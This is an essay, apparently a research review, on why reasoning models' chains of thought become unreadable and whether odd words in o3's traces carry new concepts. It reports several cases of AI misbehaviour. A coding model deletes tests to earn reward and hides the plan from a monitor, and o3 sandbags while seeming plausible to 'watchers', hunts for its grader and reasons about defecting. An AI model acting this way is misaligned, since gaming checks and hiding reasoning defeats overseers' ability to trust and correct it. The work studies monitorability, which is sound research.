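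People may still be able to learn the better division. If breakage depends on a parcel's length and weight, a packer could learn the rule in an afternoon and would soon have a name for it. The model's thought would be detached from human concepts only if nobody could learn to sort as it does, which may be the case if breakage depends on forty measurements with no simpler pattern.

Whether the model also loses the packers' concept depends on the rest of its training. If another task rewards it for understanding customers who describe their parcels as fragile, that reward favors keeping both concepts, as the weak form predicts. Without such a task, reward neither preserves nor removes the old concept, so the strong form requires some other process, such as forgetting, that erodes concepts the model no longer uses.

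### The missing premise

The parcel example shows that new words in a reasoning trace don't by themselves imply new concepts. The words can change freely because a consistent relabelling leaves every decision the same. Regrouping the parcels, however, can change the decisions and therefore the reward.

Outcome training could detach a model's thought from human concepts if categories that people cannot learn bring more reward than human categories on the tasks developers train on, and training lasts long enough for the model to find them. The model's concepts would then change even if its words stayed the same. How plausible this is depends on the task. In algebra, rules that people wrote define a faulty step, so a rival concept could do little better. Human concepts probably leave more room for improvement in predicting which molecule will bind to a protein, or which program will run fastest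 on a particular chip.

The other candidate is that words and concepts depend on the same weights, so an update that changes one also disturbs the other. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* makes a similar argument. Inventing a language is a separate and strenuous task for a person, but the commenter argues that a model can do it without special effort, because whatever the model is learning, training continually changes its token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input.

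However, an embedding can change without the concept changing, because the rest of the network can adjust to it, just as the parcel model reads its codes differently after the swap. Where the task rewards a distinction, training also tends to correct disturbances that cause mistakes. Side effects more plausibly threaten distinctions the task doesn't reward. Training on mathematics makes almost no use of fairness and honesty, so the concepts people most want a model to keep may be the least protected. But training may also barely change a concept it never uses. Researchers have to compare a model's activations before and after outcome training to find out which effect is larger.

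### The KL penalty and the weight of pretraining

One reply to the argument is that developers can penalise a model for moving away from its earlier self. In the parcel example, such a penalty protects the notation better than the concept. Suppose the frozen reference model writes its usual code with probability 0.99 and the other code with probability 0.01, and a new model does the reverse. The KL divergence at that token is

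0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.5

With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the swap incurs a penalty of about 0.18 and gains nothing, which favours the old codes. Even a much smaller β would favour them.

The model that regroups the parcels writes a different code for 20 of the 100. Its average divergence is about 0.9, so the penalty at DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 is 0.036, while its reward rises by about 0.20. If the training objective is average reward minus β times the divergence, training favors the new concept. Developers would need a β above roughly 0.22 to prevent this, more than five times DeepSeekMath's value. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the penalty is below 0.001, and it is zero in the recipes that drop the penalty term.

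A better reply appeals to the influence of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues argue that pretraining gives models a strong "natural language prior", so that in practice they use the trace much as people use language. *Linguistic Imperialism in AI* concedes that, for now, habits from next-token prediction outweigh the pressure of reinforcement learning, but doubts that this will last. The prior could also protect human concepts. The parcel model can earn 0.80 with the human division from the start, and GRPO can reinforce a better division only if the model sometimes tries it. If the better division depends on forty measurements, the model may never produce enough of it by chance for training to build on.

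Midtraining complicates this reply. 1a3orn expects developers to alternate between midtraining and reinforcement learning over several generations of models. If each model picks up its predecessor's oddities, small departures from human usage in each round of outcome training could add up. Developers can also use midtraining to restore ordinary language, so its effect depends on which traces they keep.

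### How much reinforcement learning is growing

People who hold the detachment view reply that pretraining will not dominate for much longer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, once compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake made almost entirely of self-supervised prediction. *Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden* argues that developers had begun to scale it up seriously by 2024, and that spending on it may be approaching parity with spending on pretraining in 2026. The essay describes this comparison as crude and gives no figures.

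In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) credit reinforcement learning with the recent progress of reasoning models and expect the trend to continue. Karpathy has since become more doubtful that reinforcement learning will produce real breakthroughs, but he still expects its use in fine-tuning to grow substantially, as The Decoder reports in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

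Even if reinforcement learning used as much computation as pretraining, it would not necessarily influence the model's concepts as much. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per trace, and about 0.8 bits when a quarter of the attempts succeed, while pretraining supplies a target for every token. Reinforcement learning also uses much of its computation to write out attempts, since the model has to finish each one before it can receive a reward. This weakens the counter-reply without refuting it, because a little information can still have a large effect if it consistently favors the same changes.

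The effect of outcome training also depends on what the rewards measure. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines signals from the environment according to the user's goal, and that developers adjust using the user's feedback. They count a person's report that a cake was tasty as a signal from the environment. An agent with such a reward benefits from understanding what people mean by "tasty" or "tired", so more reinforcement learning of this kind could strengthen its human concepts. The case for detachment is therefore strongest for long training on outcomes that involve no human judgement, such as the speed of a program.

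More reinforcement learning could also change the architecture. *Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden* argues that such scaling reduces the efficiency advantage of the current Transformer design, so developers may turn to networks that pass activations from one step to the next without converting them to text. Such a model might leave no reasoning trace, but people would still need to know whether its concepts were human.

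### What the detachment view predicts

If this view is right, longer outcome training of the same pretrained model should produce more features that influence its behaviour but that people cannot learn to apply. The effect should be largest on tasks where concepts other than human ones would get more reward. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model for equally long, one on tasks where human concepts already work best and one on tasks where different concepts get more reward. Mainly the second copy should acquire new concepts if selection by reward drives the change, whereas both should if the change is a side effect of updating the weights.

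The weak and strong forms differ in what happens to the human concepts the model started with. If the weak form is true, simple classifiers should still find those concepts in the model's activations, and strengthening or weakening the corresponding features should still change what the model does. If the strong form is true, the classifiers should start to fail on unusual cases, or, where a concept is still present but no longer used, they should keep working while changes to its features stop affecting what the model does.

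If an odd passage expresses a concept that people lack, we should also expect that no short translation into plain English will have the same effect on the answer. A longer explanation might work if the concept is merely new, but not if people cannot learn it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers two scores that could track such changes, one for legibility and one for coverage, which is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. If the parcel model writes "fragile, so by hand", anyone can follow it. But a packer who applies the usual sense of "fragile" would route 20 out of 100 parcels differently, and nothing in the trace would explain why. Coverage should therefore fall before legibility does.

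Emmons and colleagues found that several frontier models scored high on both measures on difficult benchmarks. This is evidence against advanced detachment in those models, at least on those tasks. The evidence is limited because a language model assigned the scores in place of a human reader, and it may not notice when a word is used in a slightly different sense.

Readable traces are also hard to interpret when nobody outside the company knows how it trained the model. In the comments on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to a related claim, that traces drift by default unless developers intervene. If unreadable traces support that claim and undisclosed interventions explain away readable ones, no trace could count against it. The detachment view has the same problem unless its holders test it on models with fully documented training. Both forms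 of the view would be hard to defend if people could still learn every new concept that researchers found in a model after very long outcome training on impersonal rewards, with no KL penalty and no reward for readability.

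## The case that unreadable text carries no thought, and how it has been tested

The notation and detachment views both assume that an unreadable passage expresses something. It is hard to believe that a sequence like "illusions illusions marinade" does, and someone who takes it for an alien idea may be reading meaning into a repetition error.

### Six possible causes

In October 2025, 1a3orn listed six possible causes of strange traces, several of which could operate at once. The most familiar is a new and better language, in which the model gives words new senses because this helps it reach right answers. Another is spandrels, text that doesn't help the model but that training reinforced because it appeared alongside successful reasoning. A third is context refresh, in which a model stuck in a repetitive line of reasoning writes a few hundred irrelevant tokens. These tokens express nothing,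 but they leave the old reasoning further back in the text, which makes a fresh approach more likely.

Deliberate obfuscation would mean the model is hiding its reasoning from people. In natural drift, usage changes for no particular reason. Conflicting shards are learned routines that interfere with each other when a question triggers both. People have a similar difficulty naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue.

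1a3orn attached predictions to each cause. They bear on the three views as follows:

| Cause | A prediction | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | Deleting the odd words greatly reduces accuracy | Notation or detachment |
| Spandrels | Deleting them makes little or no difference | No-content |
| Context refresh | They come in large blocks, and deleting them reduces accuracy somewhat | No-content |
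| Deliberate obfuscation | They are more common when the model expects a human reader | Mainly notation |
| Natural drift | Penalising them does not reduce accuracy | Notation or detachment |
| Conflicting shards | They appear mainly on untypical questions | No-content |

Existing evidence already conflicts with some of these predictions. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance, so natural drift is probably not the whole explanation. o3 uses "marinade" at least as often on ordinary science puzzles as on alignment questions, which give more reason to expect that people are checking, and this does not fit the obfuscation explanation.

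1a3orn also distinguishes whether the text is useful from whether it is thought. Deleting a passage tests only whether it is useful. If accuracy falls, the passage may have contained a step of the reasoning, or it may have helped without containing any, as a walk around the block can help a person think.

### How training can reinforce a useless repetition

Suppose a model attempts an algebra problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times. As in the earlier example, GRPO gives every token in the successful traces an advantage of +1.73. All four successful traces contain the decisive step, and none of the others do. After that step, the model has a 10% chance of writing "so so so" before it continues, but this never affects the answer.

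On average, 0.4 of the four successful traces would contain the stumble, but this time two do, and "so so so" gets the same +1.73 as the decisive step. The two traces without the stumble also get +1.73 for whatever they contain at that point, and making one continuation more probable makes the others less so. If N of the four traces contain the stumble, the net push on it is proportional to

1.73 × (N − 0.4)

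This comes to +2.77 when N is 2 and −0.69 when N is 0, the most common case. Over many questions the pushes cancel out, as they should for a habit that doesn't affect the reward.

A useless habit therefore needs some help to become common. It could spread by chance, as a neutral mutation can in a small population. If chance raises the habit's probability from 10% to 60% over several sampled groups, nothing in the reward lowers it again. The habit could also spread because it shares weights with something useful, since the update that strengthens the decisive step may also strengthen whatever tends to follow it. A length penalty works against both routes because the habit uses tokens, and a KL penalty pulls the habit's probability back towards the reference model's. Such habits should be most common in training recipes that use neither penalty.

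Meta observed a similar pattern when it trained CWM, a research model for writing code. According to a passage from Meta's report that a commenter quoted under 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but it "can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in multi-step software tasks. The early decline suggests that most gibberish hinders the model's work. The later rise could be luck, as in the algebra example, or some of the gibberish could have been useful.

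### Attempts to produce gibberish

If training can create useless text, researchers should be able to produce it deliberately. A team in SPAR, a research mentoring programme, tried this in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (January 2026). The team took two small models that had learned from R1's outputs and trained them further with GRPO on mathematics problems. Another language model graded the traces for readability.

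One variable was the sampling temperature, which controls how often the program picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable text, several runs kept or improved their accuracy on school arithmetic problems while their traces filled with stray tokens, such as "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and 并不意味 ("does not mean"). The reasoning that led to the answer stayed in plain language between these tokens, which the models seemed to have learned to ignore. At 1.3, or without the bonus, the team saw little or no strange text on these problems. The same tokens appeared in runs with different random seeds, so chance alone cannot explain them, and something about the starting model must have made them more likely than others.

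The team also reversed the sign of the KL term, so that it rewarded the model for moving away from the reference. The model often solved the problem in plain text and then added a long stretch of junk, in one case hundreds of punctuation marks, although it could have earned the reward by inventing a private code. When the team lowered the sampling temperature to 0.3, the traces often stayed readable throughout, despite the reward.

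Length budgets were meant to encourage compression. The reward was

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |budget − length|

With a budget of 10 tokens, a correct response of 270 tokens still receives a reward of 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. The model settled at about that length after 8,000 examples. Its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 88.8% when its budget was 500 tokens. In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens, it mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its responses to be exactly 50 tokens long. Another run lowered the budget gradually, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The team found no good examples of reasoning that was compressed, unreadable and still effective.

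These results are evidence against the idea that pressure for brevity or novelty readily produces a new language of thought. But the models were small, the training was short by the standards of large developers, and most of the problems needed no new concepts. The team also judged the gibberish useless only by reading it, and suggested removing it and retraining the model for comparison as a next step.

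### Reasoning that has outlived its use

Text that once helped a model may no longer do so. Caleb Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that many patterns in reasoning traces are leftovers from earlier in training, like an organ a species no longer needs. A model may first learn to solve a task by writing out the steps, and later learn to compute the answer directly in its activations. The steps stay in the trace because nothing penalises them.

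Biddulph's main example is a model that decides on loan applications. Its reward depends on a rule it has to discover, such as approving only Canadian applicants. After training it follows the rule, but its traces discuss other details of the application and do not mention nationality. At Biddulph's request, Andy Arditi, one of the researchers who had built this setup, made the model give its recommendation without writing any reasoning:

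| Condition | Share of recommendations that follow the rule |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original instructions | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the model can do most of the work without the trace, and attributes the remaining loss to the model being unused to answering immediately. The table partly supports this explanation, since changing only the instructions recovered almost 8 percentage points. The other 18 points remain unexplained, and the model may have lost some of them because it needed the trace.

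Biddulph applies the same idea to an experiment by OpenAI, in which a coding model could earn its reward by deleting the tests its program had to pass. When OpenAI used a monitor to penalise any mention of this plan, the model wrote long apparent attempts to solve the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph suspects these attempts were left over from early in training, when the model really was trying to solve the problem.

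A commenter doubted that much vestigial text would survive training that rewarded only outcomes and strongly penalised length. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2's clipped traces, which come from training with such a penalty, should contain less vestigial text than R1's.

The loan decisions and the deleted tests both involve fluent English. Text can look normal with no thought behind it, so strangeness is not a reliable sign that thought is missing.

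### Dots and swapped traces

Meaningless text can help a model by giving it more computation before it answers. Each extra token adds a pass through the network, and later passes can use the activations from earlier ones. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that Transformers trained for the purpose could use rows of dots to solve some problems that they could not solve by answering immediately. Something similar may happen in deployed models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found long runs of dots in GPT-5's traces. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay noticed that nearly every block contained exactly 16 dots, so the number of dots probably did not encode anything.

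Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, investigated whether the content of a trace has to be relevant at all. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal. Each line of a trace records that the algorithm has added a square to its list or finished with one. A program can therefore check whether a trace is a valid run of A\*, which is not possible for a trace in English.

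Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained only on solutions, but often found a correct path after writing an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with the trace for a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Further training with GRPO made solutions more accurate but did not consistently make traces more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. Trace length was also only weakly related to how much work the maze required.

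*Position* (2025) argues from such findings that people should stop calling these tokens "thinking". The maze experiment shows that training on a trace can help a model even if the trace has nothing to do with the problem. But it doesn't show that large reasoning models work this way, because the maze models had only half a billion parameters, performed one task and had never learned a human language. An invalid run of A\* might also contain useful information in some other form, although this is less likely with the swapped traces, because the model learned to write about the wrong maze.

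In arithmetic, some tokens clearly matter more than others. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing every token except numbers and symbols from the traces had little effect on performance. The models needed the intermediate results but mostly did not need the words around them. The results could also be written in another form. When special tokens, each standing for a whole number, replaced the digits, models did better than with ordinary traces on products of two five-digit numbers, but worse on a task that required them to store larger numbers.

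*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a calculation from one pass of the network to the next, from reasoning text, which is what a person reads in those tokens. On this account, a token can matter to the calculation without having its English meaning. Such a token can still have content, since an odd word that reliably stands for a number expresses a human concept. Evidence that a trace's English meaning doesn't matter therefore supports the no-content view only if the tokens carry no other information.

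### Jose's study of 14 models

Small models trained on mazes and loans can show what is possible, but not what happens in the traces that prompted the debate. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025), who also writes as Jozdien, tested 14 existing models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. He removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten of the models were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's outputs.

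OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the traces, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. Jose considered text with scores above 5 difficult to monitor. For the closer analyses, Jose divided each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and graded them separately. In one trace about a chemistry problem, a chunk that scored 5 contained "the benz Sibelius", apparently instead of "the benzyne". A later chunk, which scored 8, contained "Mom likes y'all base abstracts".

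All the reasoning models except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to readable text for the answer. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegibly, although it shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, so Jose attributed the illegibility to reinforcement learning. The traces usually began legibly and got worse. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after adjusting for length.

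Jose then tested whether QwQ used its illegible text, by cutting each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and making the model answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36%, and the paper reports a 53% fall in accuracy. Both figures would fit a drop from about 40% correct to 19%. The cut should have made little difference if the legible part contained all the useful reasoning. Repeating the test with 500-character chunks produced similar results.

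Another experiment, however, found almost no correlation between legibility and correctness. Jose took 100 samples from QwQ on each question and compared the legibility of each trace with whether it reached the right answer. Legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was 0.061.

Jose concluded that the illegible text served some purpose, but that the models were unlikely to have found alien concepts or a compressed code that worked better than natural language. If they had, the illegible traces should have succeeded more often. This is a reasonable argument against a large advantage, but a smaller one could be hidden because a model may write less legibly when an attempt is already going badly. The correlation between legibility and success would also be near zero if the illegible traces expressed non-human concepts that worked no better than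 human ones.

### Why cutting the text can hurt when legibility makes no difference

The two results can both hold because cutting garbled text compares it with no text, while repeated sampling compares it with a readable alternative. Suppose a problem takes five steps. In one sample, QwQ writes all five in plain English. In another, it writes three in plain English and two in garbled text that still contains the intermediate results. If both kinds of sample succeed equally often, legibility does not correlate with accuracy. But cutting the garbled text from the second sample removes two of the five steps, so accuracy falls.

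The cut also removes more than gibberish. A commenter on Jose's post imagined a trace that adds 43, 29, 86 and 12, with the irrelevant word "marinade" scattered among the calculations. If the experimenter cuts the trace where "marinade" first appears, most of the sum is lost and the model has to guess. The commenter proposed deleting only the nonsensical words. Jose agreed that useful words were probably mixed in with useless ones, but doubted that current models could tell them apart. When Jose asked a version of Claude to explain one of the garbled passages, it replied only that it was confused.

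Even careful deletion would give the model unfamiliar input. QwQ learned to answer after finishing a trace in its own style, so a trace that stops halfway or has words missing is unlike anything in its training. Some of the loss in performance could come from the unfamiliar input alone, as Biddulph believes it did with the loan model. Jose expected some loss of this kind and cited earlier work in which training a model on paraphrased traces reduced performance by about 3 to 4%.

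Retraining could separate the two effects. An experimenter would delete the illegible words from many traces, train the model on the edited versions until it was used to them, and measure its accuracy again. The commenter was 90% confident that no model in the study would lose more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for traces at least as illegible as o3's. Biddulph suggested also trying a version that replaced the deleted words with dots. If accuracy recovered with the dots but not without them, the model needed the extra passes through the network but not those particular words.

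Jose and Biddulph also disagreed about what "vestigial" means. Jose thought the strange tokens might trigger forward passes that do useful reasoning, which would make the tokens useful even though they don't contain the reasoning. For Biddulph, a vestigial token contributes nothing, and deleting it does harm only because its absence confuses the model.

### The dispute over faulty servers

Some of the gibberish may not have come from training. Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. Nostalgebraist, who had often used R1 this way, found its traces almost always fluent, but knew that some companies configured the model incorrectly. Their versions occasionally produced a "token soup" of unrelated words in both the trace and the answer. Jose at first replied that the illegible traces had still appeared consistently without the hosts that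 advertised a compressed version of the model.

In April 2026, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code and a different host, and published the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Jose's requests had all gone to a company called Targon. Nostalgebraist used Novita:

| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
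| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none that was illegible in any meaningful sense. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies had compressed the model to the same degree. The difference in accuracy was greatest on the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible. On questions with an average illegibility of at least 7, Targon's version was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This makes it hard to argue that Targon was running the true R1 and Novita an inferior copy, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so neither can be compared with an official version.

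Jose found this convincing and accepted, in a reply to nostalgebraist, that faulty setups had contaminated the R1 results, that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions, and that testing each host's accuracy first would have been better. Jose had also heard from others that the grader gave some legible text high scores because it was hard to follow.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also from April 2026, reports similar difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and detecting it with language models. Its author explained in a comment on Jose's post that different graders gave inconsistent scores, and that some may have penalised Chinese words that made sense in context. The author also gave QwQ complete traces and sampled several answers to each. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but this effect disappeared after controlling for length.

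The correction mainly affects the claim that outcome training made R1 illegible. The cutting and resampling experiments used QwQ, and Jose thinks, without much confidence, that the choice of host affects them less. Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than legible reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed, having claimed only that Targon's gibberish was no more helpful than readable text. Nostalgebraist suspected that it was no more helpful than stopping early either, but had not tested this.

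### How much unreadable text reveals about concepts

A server fault can produce nonsense from any model, and training can reinforce a repetition by luck whether or not the model thinks entirely in human categories. Neither kind of text is therefore evidence for the detachment view over the notation view. The same is probably true of long loops of repeated words, even if some of them help the model by refreshing its context or giving it more time.

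A passage is relevant if its particular words matter. To test this, researchers would replace the words with dots, retrain the model, and see whether accuracy stays lower. Neither Jose nor the SPAR team ran this test. The 53% fall in accuracy shows that QwQ needed something after the point where Jose cut the trace, but that could have been a line of ordinary arithmetic between two nonsense words.

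Finding that a passage has no content is not evidence that the model's concepts are human. The maze models found correct paths after writing traces about other mazes, so they must have solved the mazes they were given in their activations, using categories that could have been of any kind. Deleting strange text can rule it out as a misleading source of evidence, but only studying the activations can provide a better one.

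Odd words in otherwise sensible sentences are better candidates for carrying thought than long stretches of gibberish. In the o3 passage about deliberately doing badly at a task, the model also writes that it wants to appear plausible to "watchers", apparently meaning people who might check its work. Deleting that word would remove part of the plan.

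## Whether words in OpenAI's o3 traces changed their meaning

o3 seems to use several words in its own way, including "watchers". Users never see o3's raw traces, but OpenAI gave researchers at Apollo access to them, including some from before the model had finished training. The researchers could therefore check whether the words changed meaning during training or only became more common.

Most of the evidence comes from Bronson Schoen, an Apollo researcher, and colleagues at OpenAI. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) counted the odd words. Six months later, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked a few words through training.

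### How common the odd words are

To find unusual words, Schoen and colleagues compared each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency on the web:

ratio = (word's share of trace text) / (word's share of web text)

Schoen said in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the web text dated from 2017, before language models could have influenced it. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, citing the paper, said the ratio reached 60,000 for "overshadow". At that ratio, a word that normally appears once in ten million words would appear six times in every thousand, or two or three times on a printed page.

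Traces from another model on the same questions would be a fairer baseline than web text, because any model working through a problem will write "wait" and "check" more often than people do on the web. But a better baseline would probably not remove much of the excess, since "overshadow" has no obvious use in a chemistry problem.

1a3orn had guessed that the published passages were the strangest of about a thousand, but withdrew the guess after seeing these figures. 1a3orn still thought the examples people quote were unrepresentative. Schoen replied that the paper almost always pairs a chosen example with a random one.

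After adjusting for trace length, the odd words were more common on GPQA, the science questions that Jose also used, than in alignment tests. Science questions give a model little reason to think about oversight, so if "overshadow" and "marinade" were mainly code words for it, they should be rarer on GPQA. Most of their uses therefore probably have another explanation.

A word can also have a high count because the model keeps repeating one phrase. One reader searched the published traces from a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) and found "marinade" 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

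### Following words through training

OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, then gave it safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya took checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the capability stage and compared their traces on five scenarios. In one, the model fills in a survey about the powers it would like in a later deployment, then must give a copy to a safety board that will refuse any upgrade if the answers seem too power-seeking. In another, it records readings that exceed a limit and has a reason to falsify them. The other three are an impossible coding task, a quiz on which a high score would block the model's deployment, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

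Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario's story. Metagaming became more common during capability training, in both capability and alignment tests. Across the paper's alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training included no alignment scenarios. In the falsified-log scenario, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer traces do not explain the change.

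The analysis OpenAI published follows four words in detail: "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". For each use, it records whether the word referred to something inside the story, such as an inspector visiting the plant, or outside it, such as a program grading the model's transcript. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that a language model made these judgements.

All four words were rare early in capability training. They later became more common, and a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the story. In Schoen's example, a "watcher" might at first be whoever checks the answer to the current problem, while later traces describe watchers as possibly judging the model's answers in aggregate.

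Words like "illusions" and "disclaim" stand out in a frequency count, but the researchers found "watchers" and "scoreboard", which do not, only after extensive reading by hand. They may have missed other ordinary words whose use changed, especially any that did not become more common.

### A new meaning or a new subject

A word can refer to something more often without changing its meaning. In an election year, "the race" refers to politics more often because people talk more about politics. Since o3 was writing more about graders in general, any word it already used for observers would have referred to graders more often.

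Suppose the model mentions outside observers E times and observers inside the story I times. It chooses the word "watchers" for a fraction a of the outside mentions and a fraction b of the inside ones. The share of "watchers" that refers to outside observers is then

aE / (aE + bI)

A rise in E reflects a new subject, and a rise in a reflects a new convention. Either can produce the pattern that Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed, as these invented figures show:

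| | E | I | a | b | Uses of "watchers" | Share outside the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 20 | 80 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 20% |
| Later, new subject only | 320 | 80 | 10% | 10% | 40 | 80% |
| Later, new convention only | 20 | 80 | 80% | 5% | 20 | 80% |

To separate a change in word use from a change in subject, researchers would have to collect every mention of a grader, whatever the wording, and calculate what share used "watchers" at each checkpoint. The published analysis starts from particular words instead, so it cannot separate the two effects. Metagaming did increase, so the new subject probably accounts for part of the change. It probably does not account for all of it, because "scoreboard" and "aggregator" are unusual names for a grading system.

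1a3orn accepts that a model might give "watchers" a more specialised sense, but says that bored nine-year-olds can invent more of a language than that in five minutes. Schoen objects that the changes in o3 go beyond slightly more formal senses of familiar words, and that nobody in the debate claims o3 invented a language from nothing. They disagree about how far o3's use of words shifted and whether such shifts happen by default. Neither infers from these words that o3 has concepts people lack.

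### "Redwood", "Myself" and "illusions"

METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, o3 seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and in the five scenarios the name appeared more often than "OpenAI". In the scenario where it was most common, it appeared about once every 2,900 tokens.

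This looks like a clear change of meaning, but it could also be a mistaken belief. Someone who calls a vacuum cleaner a hoover may use the word for every vacuum cleaner, or may think that Hoover made that one. Similarly, if o3 believes that Redwood wrote most of the tests it encounters, it is using the name correctly but is wrong about who wrote the tests. The charts on OpenAI's blog also include odd cases in which "Redwood" appears with names such as "PharmaQualityBot" or "Mine Safety". These tend to occur when the model recalls similar tasks that it may have made up, which suggests that at least some uses involve false memories. Telling the model who wrote a test would help settle this, because if it still called the test "Redwood", the name would have become a general term.

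The meaning of "Myself" is more disputed. o3 often writes it with a capital letter where a person would write "I". Schoen thinks it generally refers to the model as the author of the reasoning, as distinct from "ChatGPT", which gives the final answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the model reasons that "Myself" can defect because training will make "ChatGPT" cooperate. Nostalgebraist had the same idea at first but became less sure, because "Myself" seemed interchangeable with "I" or "we" in most passages. Schoen later pointed to traces in which o3 seemed to distinguish "Myself" from "ChatGPT" clearly, but could release only a few of them.

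"Overshadow" sometimes has a recognisable sense. In one published trace, a developer's rule "overshadows" a user's instruction because developers outrank users, so the word means roughly "overrides". Elsewhere o3 uses it as a noun with no apparent meaning, as in "They may test overshadow". Schoen could likewise understand "illusions" when o3 wrote about an illusion of passing a test, but found that such words made sense only about a third of the time. Apollo hoped to compile a dictionary of them but gave up because their meanings depended too much on context.

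| Word | Sense that readers recovered | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Watchers | Whoever may check the model's work | Fairly consistent |
| Scoreboard, aggregator | A scoring or feedback system outside the story | More often as training continued |
| Redwood | AI safety and evaluations in general | Broadly, with odd exceptions |
| Myself | The author of the reasoning | Disputed |
| Overshadow | Override | In some sentences |
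| Illusions | A false appearance | In some sentences |

### The concepts behind the words

Every sense in the table is one that people already have. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" kept their spelling but probably came to stand for different concepts, which reviewers identified as graders, observers and tests. A newcomer could learn to read "watchers" correctly from a few examples. This evidence suggests that o3's words shifted from one human-anchored concept to another, as when the algebra checker began to use "error" only for sign mistakes.

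The model's behaviour also fits this reading. As explicit reasoning about reward increased, o3 more often searched its files for the grader it assumed was there. In the quiz scenario, references to evaluation increased greatly when a high score would block deployment, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block it. A model with a concept of an examiner would have more reason to think about one in the first case, where the rule gives it a motive to do badly.

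Later work by Apollo tested the concept of a grader more directly. According to The Cognitive Revolution, researchers told models what the grader, the user, OpenAI or EU law preferred, and then reversed those stated preferences. The models' behaviour followed the grader's stated preferences but not the others'. The researchers changed the models' input rather than their activations, but the result suggests that something close to the human concept of a grader affects what such models do.

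However, the model's category may have different boundaries from the researchers'. o3 uses "training" and "evaluation" somewhat interchangeably, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya often could not say which of the two it believed it was in. They also tried steering the model by adding a direction to its activations that was meant to separate evaluation from deployment. The results were mixed, and on some tests the model stopped misbehaving whether they pushed it towards "evaluation" or "deployment". They took this as support for their view that "evaluation versus deployment" is the wrong concept for this model, although steering can also fail because the chosen direction captures the concept badly.

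If they are right, o3 may group together all situations in which something is scoring it, whether or not they count as training. People do not usually sort situations this way, but they can easily learn to, so the category would still be human-anchored. But if o3 once distinguished training from evaluation, its concepts would have changed as well as its wording. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran the steering experiments on a late checkpoint and on the finished model, so the results do not show whether o3 already grouped these situations together earlier in training.

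### Meanings that nobody recovered

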